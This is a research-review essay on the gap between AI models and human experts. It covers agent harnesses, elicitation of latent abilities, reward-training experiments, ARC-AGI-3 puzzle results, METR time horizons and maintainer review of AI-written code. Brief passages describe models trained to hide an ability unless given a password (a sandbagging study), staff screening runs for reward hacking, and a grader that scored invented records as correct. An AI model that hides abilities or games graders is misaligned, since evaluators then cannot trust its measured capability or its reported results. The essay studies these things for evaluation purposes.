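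On average across the four areas, the choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness for 12%. Another 12% came from particular pairings of model and harness, because a harness that suited one model could hinder another. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs. In the two areas that required an answer, the harnesses differed mainly in whether the model delivered one. Answer rates differed by up to 54 percentage points, but on questions answered under every harness, scores usually differed by 2 to 6 points. A model that knows the answer but doesn't submit it gets the same score as one that doesn't know it.

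The researchers then built their own harness and switched off one feature at a time. At normal input limits, compaction happened in only 2–5% of runs, so they cut the limit to about 65,000 tokens to test it. Without compaction, the record exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 website runs by Qwen3.6-35B, and the model's score fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. Removing a displayed plan made no difference to that model on the websites, but GPT-OSS-120B lost nearly all of its score there. Its typical run shrank from about 176 turns to 63, so the plan seems to have kept it working longer. These are small models, and the study compares them only with one another, so the results are weak evidence about how frontier models compare with people.

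Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice between comparable frontier models. On a set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models in the standard harness scored within 4.9 points of one another. In the medical study, the model mattered more than the harness in all four areas, but the models it compared may have been less evenly matched. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the harness can reverse a ranking. On one set of coding tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% in Codex, but MiniMax M3 won by 63% to 32% in a harness called OpenCode.

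The same study shows why researchers should test a suspected cause before accepting it. Kimi K2.7 scored about 12 out of 100 on office workflows in a harness called Pi and 70 in OpenCode. In 40.5% of its attempts in Pi, the model said it would do something and then didn't do it. This fault seems to explain little of the gap, because the attempts with it scored less than 1.3 points below the attempts without it.

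### When the harness does the work

A new harness may raise a model's score because it contains its designer's understanding of the task, rather than because the old harness was limiting the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked stronger models to write harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, using a 5% sample of questions about what characters in a story believe or want. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score on the full tests from 0.49 to 0.91 without any training. Much of the gain came from ordinary code that did the reasoning for the model, and on one of the four tests the rules of the task were enough to work out the answers.

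In one extreme case, the choice of model barely affected the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited their own test of collecting trade records from an unreliable source. Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5, and a script with no AI model scored 96.8, because the harness handled the retries, cleaning and submission. The grader checked only the form of the results, so invented records scored as well as correct ones. When the researchers left the decisions to the models and also checked the records themselves, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 to zero. Neither change alone separated the models properly.

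*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) recommends testing several harnesses, from a bare instruction to a detailed procedure, because an open task tests whether an agent can discover a method, while a detailed procedure tests whether it can carry one out.

A crude harness causes the opposite error and understates the model's ability. In *AutoLab* (2026), a test of long research and engineering tasks, models gave up too early in a harness designed for short code repairs, so the researchers had to add instructions to keep going. *ReCreate* (2026) reports that one model solved 147 software problems in the best of five harnesses and 184 in at least one of the five. Some of the 37 extra problems are due to luck, since five attempts in the same harness would also solve more problems than one attempt.

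### Fine-tuning on expert work

Even if fine-tuning on experts' work closes much of a gap, as the data view predicts, the model may already have had the ability without showing it. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides elicitation methods into prompting, with or without a better harness, and fine-tuning for the specific task.

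A hidden ability and a missing one can look identical beforehand, according to Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They tell the two apart by how much the model has to learn from the examples:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error in predicting the answer to example $i$ just before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is its average error on new examples after training. Suppose the error starts at 2 bits per example and ends at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. If it drops to 0.5 after ten examples, the errors sum to 515 bits and the EDL is 15 bits. If it falls steadily over all 1,000, the EDL is about 750 bits. The starting and final errors are the same in both cases, but in the first the model probably knew most of the task before training.

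*Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to real models, found that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, and sometimes required just one example. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen connections recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. A gap that closes this easily is weak evidence that the model lacked data about the work.

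Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, tested elicitation methods on models they had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Because they knew the ability was there, they could see which methods missed it. According to their summary, fine-tuning worked best, a few examples in the prompt worked moderately well, and changing the model's internal activity directly was ineffective. So a failure after prompting alone is weaker evidence of a missing ability than a failure after fine-tuning.

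Fine-tuning on expert work also supplies data and a learning signal together. The work contains facts and steps the model may not have seen, and choosing it over other work trains the model toward good work. Fine-tuning a second copy on the same amount of mediocre work is one way to separate these effects. The gains may also depend on the harness. In *DCAS* (2026), every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one harness it hadn't trained in.

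### The same data with a reward added

Researchers can test for a missing signal by training two copies of a model on the same examples and also training one of them on scores for its own attempts. *RLSR* (2025) did something close to this by fine-tuning models on expert answers and then using the same answers to score the models' own attempts. All three models followed open-ended instructions better after this than after fine-tuning alone, with both sets of examples.

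The comparison needs a third copy of the model, trained with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 29.1 points and random rewards by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are better, so most of the 29.1-point gain can't have come from information in the rewards.

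One possible explanation is that the training data included the test questions. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave consistent gains on a clean test, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes as a program that generates fresh arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that on another newer test, the model made a small gain on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, perhaps because it had learned the answer format. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open, because a detail of the training method might also have strengthened habits the model already had.

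### The same difficulty at growing length

The memory view predicts that a gap will widen as jobs get longer, even if no single step gets harder. Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining separate tasks, and each longer set contained all the shorter tasks. The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 fell sharply beyond a certain length, which was very short for website tasks and longer for database tasks.

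A model is more likely to fail at longer tasks even if its error rate stays constant, so researchers should compare its success rate on long tasks with the rate those errors would produce. If a model succeeds at 85% of separate tasks, it should complete a sequence of five about 44% of the time ($0.85^5$). A much lower rate suggests that length itself causes failures, perhaps because the model forgets earlier information.

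### A new kind of task with equal exposure

The claim that models lack something more basic is easiest to test on tasks that are new to both people and models. Researchers can invent a task after the model's training has ended, give people and models the same instructions, examples and attempts, and measure how fast each side improves. ARC Prize's puzzles and Epoch AI's card game are attempts at this. Scores after one, five and twenty examples are more useful than a single score, because a side that starts ahead may just have more relevant knowledge.

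People and models can't have exactly equal exposure, since people have spent years handling objects and models have read an enormous amount. A test may also be more familiar to some models than to others. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users compared agents from 2025 working on identical computers. The agents ranked differently on tasks similar to a well-known public test than on other tasks.

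### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Data | Learning signal | Memory | Something more basic | Nothing in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, better harness | Little gain | Gain if the model can now check its work | Large gain on long jobs | Little gain unless the harness does the thinking | Moderate gain |
| Fine-tuning on expert work | Large gain that grows with more examples | Gain mainly from seeing which work is good | Gain on short jobs, little on long ones | Gain only on work like the examples | Moderate gain |
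| Same data, reward added | Little further gain | Large further gain, but not from random scores | Little further gain on long jobs | Further gain only on the rewarded work | Moderate further gain |
| Same difficulty, longer jobs | Gap depends on how familiar the steps are | Gap widens where mistakes are hard to check | Success falls faster than steady errors predict | Gap already present on short jobs | Success falls as steady errors predict |
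| New task, equal exposure | Model trails until it gets more examples | Model does better if the task gives quick scores | People pull ahead with practice | Model learns less from each example | Model trails by less with each generation |

Proponents could adjust some of these entries, and neighbouring entries often overlap. The view that nothing in particular is missing is the hardest to test on a single model, because its main prediction is that the next model will do better. Researchers would have to repeat the tests on that model under the same conditions.

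### An invented gap, worked through

Suppose loss adjusters, who report to insurers on the cost of repairing damaged buildings, write acceptable reports on 80% of 1,000 claims. A model manages 40%. Researchers run these experiments with the same claims, time limit and graders:

| Version of the model | Acceptable reports |
|---|---|
| Original harness | 40% |
| Better harness | 48% |
| Better harness, fine-tuned on 2,000 accepted reports | 64% |
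| Better harness, fine-tuned on 2,000 rejected reports | 52% |
| Better harness, fine-tuned on 50 accepted reports | 61% |
| Fine-tuned on 2,000 accepted reports, then trained on experts' scores | 70% |
| Fine-tuned on 2,000 accepted reports, then trained on random scores | 65% |

In the original harness, the model often stopped without filing a report. The better harness makes it finish, which closes 8 points of the 40-point gap. Those 8 points were caused by the weak setup and don't measure the model's skill as an adjuster.

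Fine-tuning on accepted reports closes another 16 points. This fits both the data view and the signal view, because the reports contain repair prices the model may not have known and also show what insurers accept. Fine-tuning on rejected reports, which contain many of the same prices, adds only 4 points. Fine-tuning on just fifty accepted reports adds 13, although so few can't cover many kinds of damage. The model probably knew most of the trade already and needed to learn what a good report looks like, which favours the signal view. The evidence isn't conclusive, because rejected reports may also teach bad habits.

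Training on experts' scores adds 6 points, while training on random scores adds 1. With 1,000 claims, a result near 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1-point gain could easily be chance, but the 5-point difference between the two versions probably isn't. The share of the gap that each addition closes also depends on the order of the experiments, so the scores and the reports might have closed different shares if the researchers had added the scores first.

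The remaining 10-point gap comes entirely from the 400 claims that involve five buildings. On the 600 claims with one building, the model and the adjusters both succeed 85% of the time. On the five-building claims, the model succeeds 47.5% of the time, close to the 44% expected if its error rate per building stayed the same. The adjusters reach 72.5% because they go back and correct mistakes. Showing the model the notes on all five buildings before it finishes raises its success rate only to 48%, so forgetting is an unlikely cause. The model seems to fail because it doesn't detect its own errors.

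Finally, the insurers introduce new rules for damage from home batteries. After ten worked examples, the adjusters handle 75% of such claims correctly and the model 55%. The model needs 200 examples to reach 75%. People who think the model lacks data would point out that more examples closed the gap, while those who think it lacks a more basic ability would point out that it needed twenty times as many as the adjusters. The researchers could make progress by repeating the test with the next model on a new set of rules and counting how many examples it needs.

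## Novel visual puzzles, a gap that closed in 2026

ARC Prize's puzzles are the best-known attempt to test people and models on tasks new to both. When the foundation released its third set in March 2026, the strongest models scored below 1%, on a scale where typical successful human play scores 100%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. Several groups changed only the harness during that period, so there is unusually good evidence about the gap's causes. The gap was never with skilled practitioners, though, because the human baseline comes from members of the public and nobody solves these puzzles professionally.

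### Grids with a hidden rule

The first set, ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019 with Chollet's paper defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells a side. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rules use only notions that people have without schooling, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

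People take about 30 seconds on one of these puzzles, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Programs did badly for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and language models that answered without reasoning first still did poorly however large they got. The breakthrough came in December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained the model on the public puzzles.

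ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but required more steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes to solve a puzzle. The best competition entry that year solved 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The foundation announced the next year's results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the main prize. Competition entries run offline, so they can't use commercial models such as GPT or Claude.

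ARC Prize suspects that practice explains much of the progress of frontier models on the first two sets. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful attempts. One sign of this was that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while reasoning about a puzzle, correctly translated the numbers 3 and 6 into green and magenta, though the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. If ARC Prize is right, these gaps closed because the puzzles are easy to generate and check. That would support the data and learning-signal views, but it would be little evidence of how quickly a model learns something unfamiliar.

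### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 small games, 25 of which anyone can play. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The screen has 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and a player has at most five keys, an undo and a click. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games wait for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

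The public game ls20 has seven levels. The first is a tutorial, and someone pressing keys at random has a 1 in 355 chance of winning it. From there the player has to discover roughly the following:

- The keys move the player around a map, carrying a symbol to a goal.
- The symbol has to match a target, and a marker on the map rotates it.
- Moving uses energy. Refuelling stations restore it, but each works only once.
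- Another marker changes the symbol's colour.
- On level 5 the rotating marker itself moves, so the player has to time the contact and still have enough energy to reach the goal.

Each of these is easy to understand once explained. The hard part is noticing it and testing a guess before using too much energy. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 treated the stations as reusable, walked back to an empty one and ran out of energy. According to ARC Prize, six of the 13 members of the public who tried ls20 finished all seven levels.

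### Counting moves

A system that tries everything will eventually win many games, so ARC Prize scores how few moves a player needs. The measure is relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. Level $l$ scores $S_l$, and a game with $n$ levels, of which the player completes the first $k$, scores $E$:

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^{2}\right)\qquad E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

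Here $a_l$ is the number of moves the player made on the level and $h_l$ is the human baseline. Taking twice as many moves as the baseline earns 25% for the level, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a seven-level game the weights add up to 28, so a player who matches the baseline on the first five levels and then gets stuck scores 15/28, or 54%. Neither thinking time nor running a program that doesn't interact with the game lowers the score.

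Since April 2026, the baseline for each level has been the median player among those who completed it. Previously it was the second-best player. Excluding players who didn't finish makes 100% a demanding standard. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The testers were about 500 members of the public. Each received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and got through about nine games. A typical attempt lasted seven or eight minutes. The testers were seeing the games for the first time and had a mild incentive to do well, so a practised puzzle-solver would presumably need fewer moves.

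### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now reports two scores for each model. One uses the standard harness, which is the same for every company. It shows the model the screen and carries forward only what the model writes in its visible replies. The other uses the provider adapter, which relies on the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compact the record when it gets long. The official scores below come from the technical report, ARC Prize's later announcements, Faisal, and a list in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

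| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra, run in the provider adapter at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, though it had expected models to waste moves even in games they solved.

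Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while a human attempt cost roughly $13, so people remain far cheaper regardless of the number of moves.

Opus 5 and Astra made the biggest jumps, and they are also the only models in Zeng and colleagues' list whose training data runs past the games' release in March. They can't have memorised the semi-private games, which are unpublished, but their training data may include descriptions of the format. Their developers may also have trained them on imitations of the games, as ARC Prize thinks happened with the earlier sets.

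### What the standard harness threw away

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in July. The model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet it scored 7.8% on two-dimensional puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

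The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see only about the last 40 screens, and a single hard level can take more moves than that. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with one-sixth as much output. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

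In the standard harness, Astra unexpectedly scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at the low reasoning setting (17.5%). The result fits this explanation, because a model without private reasoning has to do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. In the provider adapter, which also keeps private reasoning, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

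Chollet partly accepted the point about fairness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allowed general settings that every customer can use, but ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. ARC Prize still publishes the standard score, partly to allow like-for-like comparison and partly because it thinks a truly general AI should manage with its own notes.

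Lost memory explains nearly all of the gap between the autumn models' standard scores and 100%, but under a third of the gap for Sol, the summer model. The adapter closed 37.2 of the 37.3 points for Astra and 95% of the gap for Gemini 4 Argon. For Sol, the same two settings closed 25 of 87 points, or 29%. Even with its memory restored, Sol scored below the average tester. Something else improved between July and September, which could have been practice on similar games or a better general ability to learn.

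### Schema, and who supplies the insight

Schema is a harness that researchers at Impossible Research, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon first released in July. It doesn't change the model's weights. It asks the model to write down its theory of the game as a program, $P$, which predicts the next screen:

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1},\,z_{t+1})=P(z_t,\,o_t,\,a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current screen, $a_t$ is the move, $z_t$ is the information the program has stored from earlier, and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted screen. The harness reruns every recorded move through the program and reports where the predictions were wrong. The model can then search for a winning route inside the program without making any moves in the game. When it plays the route, the harness compares each screen with the prediction and stops at the first mismatch.

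Level 3 of ls20 shows the cycle. The program predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. The harness reported that the program explained 138 of 139 recorded moves. The model added a rule for the colour marker, reran the record and matched all 139. It then searched 795 different positions in the program and found a 15-move route. The 139 recorded moves counted towards its score, but rerunning them and searching the program used no further moves.

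On the 25 public games, Zeng and colleagues compared this with the standard harness and with each company's ordinary programming harness:

| Model | Standard harness or similar | Claude Code or Codex | Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.2–20.2% across all the models | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest setting | as above | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | as above | 58.7% | 99.2% |

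Fable 5 finished every game in fewer moves than the human baseline. The Opus 4.8 result is less stable than it looks. The July announcement, which westurner quoted on Hacker News, gave Opus 4.8 99% as well, so the earlier figure may have come from a luckier run or another version of the harness.

These models' training data ends before March 2026, so they can't have learned the games beforehand. Schema's score is therefore better evidence than Astra's of an ability the models already had. It's unclear, though, how much of the result is due to the people who designed the harness. Schema contains no facts about any particular game, and the model decides what to test and when. But the designers knew that a short program can describe worlds of this kind, and they built the whole harness around that. When Zeng and colleagues removed one part at a time, Opus 4.8's score on the ten hardest games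 fell from 72.9% to between 52.4% and 62.3%. It fell most when they removed the check that stops a plan after a wrong prediction.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested how much of that structure a strong model needs. He compared four agents built on Codex, from one that kept its theory of the game in prose to one that had to write a program and check it against every recorded screen. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the prose agent finished every public level in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. The strictest agent scored higher and also succeeded at a lower setting, but it used far more resources. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a better model often helped more than a better harness.

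So a strong model can do without most of Schema's machinery. It's less clear why the same model, Sol, scored only 62.3% when Zeng and colleagues ran it in plain Codex. Rodionov's agents had a simple controller, with no knowledge of the games, that sent them back to work when they stopped too early and prompted them again when they were stuck. This may have raised their scores considerably.

A harness can carry its designers' knowledge of particular games. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game it scored 0% both ways. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which requires no intelligence.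 For this reason it keeps public-set scores off its official board, and Rodionov warns that his results show only that the public games no longer distinguish strong agents from one another.

Individual harnesses on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* are weak evidence, since most of their scores are self-reported and they use different models. But in March, when the best official score was 0.5%, an agent that could search the log of its own game had a reported score of 50.2% on the public set. Although the public games are easier and the agent's designers knew some of them, a gap that large suggests that the official score understated what models could already do.

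### Memory, or something more basic

The evidence favors the memory view. Models with fixed weights improved greatly once they could keep their reasoning, a searchable record, or a program that encoded what they had learned. The evidence is less favorable to Chollet's version of the view that something more basic is missing, because Astra needed less experience than the median successful player.

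A defender of the view has two good replies. One is that counting moves ignores everything else the model does. A model can run through hundreds of positions in its reasoning or in a program, while the human testers had neither a computer nor a scratch pad. This matters less for Astra's 99.9%, which didn't depend on running code, though nobody can see how much its hidden reasoning contributed. The other is that the games are small and deterministic, with a definite way to win. ARC Prize agrees, and doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

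DiG-bench, a newer test of the same ability from August 2026, has 70 text games whose rules the player has to discover. At least one person solved each game on the first attempt. Claude Opus 5 won 71.4% of the games, but only 40% of the hardest. The following month Astra, in a basic harness at its highest setting, won 19 of the 21 public games, and with Schema it won all 21. Zeng and colleagues tested Astra only on the public games, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Opus 5's. Still, the results seem to fit the familiar pattern in which a new test exposes a gap and the next model closes most of it.

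MazeBench has a baseline closer to skilled play. It is a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms and 100 hidden gems. The 50 best human players have played for an average of 37 hours each and found a median of 29 gems. Astra found 33 in a 36-hour run with Schema. In plain Codex it had found 23 when its run ended, but it had made less than a third as many moves as those players average. Part of Schema's advantage was again memory. The agent learned early that a player on ice slides until something stops them. About 25,000 moves and at least 20 compactions later, it used that rule to cross an ice maze in a distant room in 38 moves, all of which went as predicted.

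These results are good evidence that current models can learn the rules of a small, consistent world as efficiently as an ordinary person. They don't show whether models can do the same in an office or a laboratory, where the rules change and a wrong guess may go unnoticed for weeks.

### What ARC Prize thinks is left

The competition part of the ARC-AGI-3 challenge is still open. Programs there run offline on the fully private games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. The remaining gap is between frontier models and the systems competitors can build without them, and has little to do with what AI can do at its best.

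Faisal writes that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test a different gap, which it calls the invention gap, on tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. The foundation sees the year's results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with Claude, as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. It thinks this took the same abilities that win the games, which are finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring.

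A proof of that kind may involve some invention, so a benchmark's designers will have to decide what counts as invention. They will also need a way to score ideas. Software can detect a win in a game, but a new idea needs a judge who can tell that it is both new and good, a difficulty central to the learning-signal view. The human baseline will be harder to establish too. If few members of the public can invent something in a short session, the foundation may have to start testing people who invent things for a living.

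## Software and research engineering projects that take days

The human baseline in software comes from professionals, unlike the baseline for ARC Prize's puzzles. The best-known measure of the gap is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model finishes about half the time. It has grown from four minutes to about a working week since 2023. Most of that growth is on tasks that a program can grade, and models still trail professionals on work that a person has to judge.

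### How METR turns scores into hours

METR times its hired professionals on each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and takes the average of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, and METR fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the task's length. In simplified notation, the chance that the agent finishes a task that takes people $t$ hours is

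$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When $t=h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h/4^{1/\beta}$. If $h$ is 16 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is 4 hours and the 99% horizon is about ten minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would need many more tasks, all of them very short. But a client who needs the work to be right nearly every time would care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

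The horizon measures how difficult a task is, although people often take it for the length of time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A long task also has to be more than a series of unrelated short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system is a long task if each fix reveals a problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. Lee gives two examples from the set METR was using in early 2026. Moving part of a program that tests trading strategies onto a graphics chip takes people about eight hours, and repairing the control software of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip takes about 30.

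### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Released or measured | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

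The estimates become much less certain as they get longer. METR's 95% interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and from 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. To place the curve, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it can't, and once an agent solves several of the hardest, few tasks that it can't do remain. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

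The remedy is to add long tasks. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, compared with 14 of 170 before. That alone cut the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive. METR pays testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and Lee expects that many programmers would have to give up their jobs to do it. METR has therefore often guessed the human times for its longest tasks instead of measuring them, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR.)

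*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new version, which METR published on 20 November. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The week-long figure for Astra comes from The Information, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) on the news site Paktechstan. Faisal also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. At that rate, going from 12 hours to 40 takes about six months. Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6, so its figure is roughly in line with the trend.

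It is well ahead of what careful observers expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In April, Lee calculated that models would reach week-long tasks sometime in 2027 if the horizon kept doubling every six or seven months. People who think nothing in particular is missing can fairly cite this record, and so can supporters of the learning-signal view, since most of METR's tasks can be checked automatically.

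### Where people fail too

People also fail at long tasks, so a 50% success rate is poor only if skilled people would do much better. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a curve to the success rates of METR's human testers and finds the task length at which it crosses the model's curve. The model is more reliable than the testers on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones. The crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The essay suggests, with a lot of uncertainty, that models could reach human level on this measure in 2026 or 2027.

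Much of the difference in speed could come from geometry. If $\beta_m$ is the slope of the model's curve and $\beta_p$ the slope of the people's, each doubling of the model's horizon moves the crossing point by

$$\frac{\beta_m}{\beta_m-\beta_p}$$

doublings. If $\beta_p$ is 0.72 times $\beta_m$, that is about 3.6, which accounts for the whole difference between 6.8 months and 1.9. So the faster trend doesn't have to mean that models are improving faster than METR thinks. It may only mean that the two curves are nearly parallel, in which case small errors in either one move the crossing point a long way. The human curve may well contain such errors, because Epoch AI suspects that the pay scheme encouraged METR's testers to give up early.

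Still, comparing a model with people on tasks of the same length shows more about the gap between them than comparing the model with a fixed 50% success rate.

### Work that a maintainer would accept

Programmers propose a change to a shared project as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, evaluates changes with tests instead. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to decide whether they would merge 296 changes written by AI models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

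The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the human baseline, so a model whose changes they accept 34% of the time scores 50%. On that scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' changes was on average 24 points lower than the rate at which those changes passed the tests. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

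METR made the task easier for the models by deleting the debugging files they had left behind and asking the maintainers not to insist on new tests. But each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models lack the ability, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The jobs were also small, and the human versions changed about 17 lines on average.

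Reviewers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because they worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected changes passed the tests and were turned down only for being badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5, from about the same time, was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. A quality gap this large between developers with similarly strong models probably comes from what each trained for, which fits the learning-signal and data views better than the idea that models lack something basic.

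METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. It calls this weak evidence, and the difference is almost zero, given the error, when the sample includes only models that were the best of their time.

Cognition, which makes coding agents, has built a benchmark around the same question. According to its *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects for the first version and spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a copy of the project and one issue. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grader uses hidden tests and a rubric written by the maintainer, which covers criteria such as whether the change breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions.

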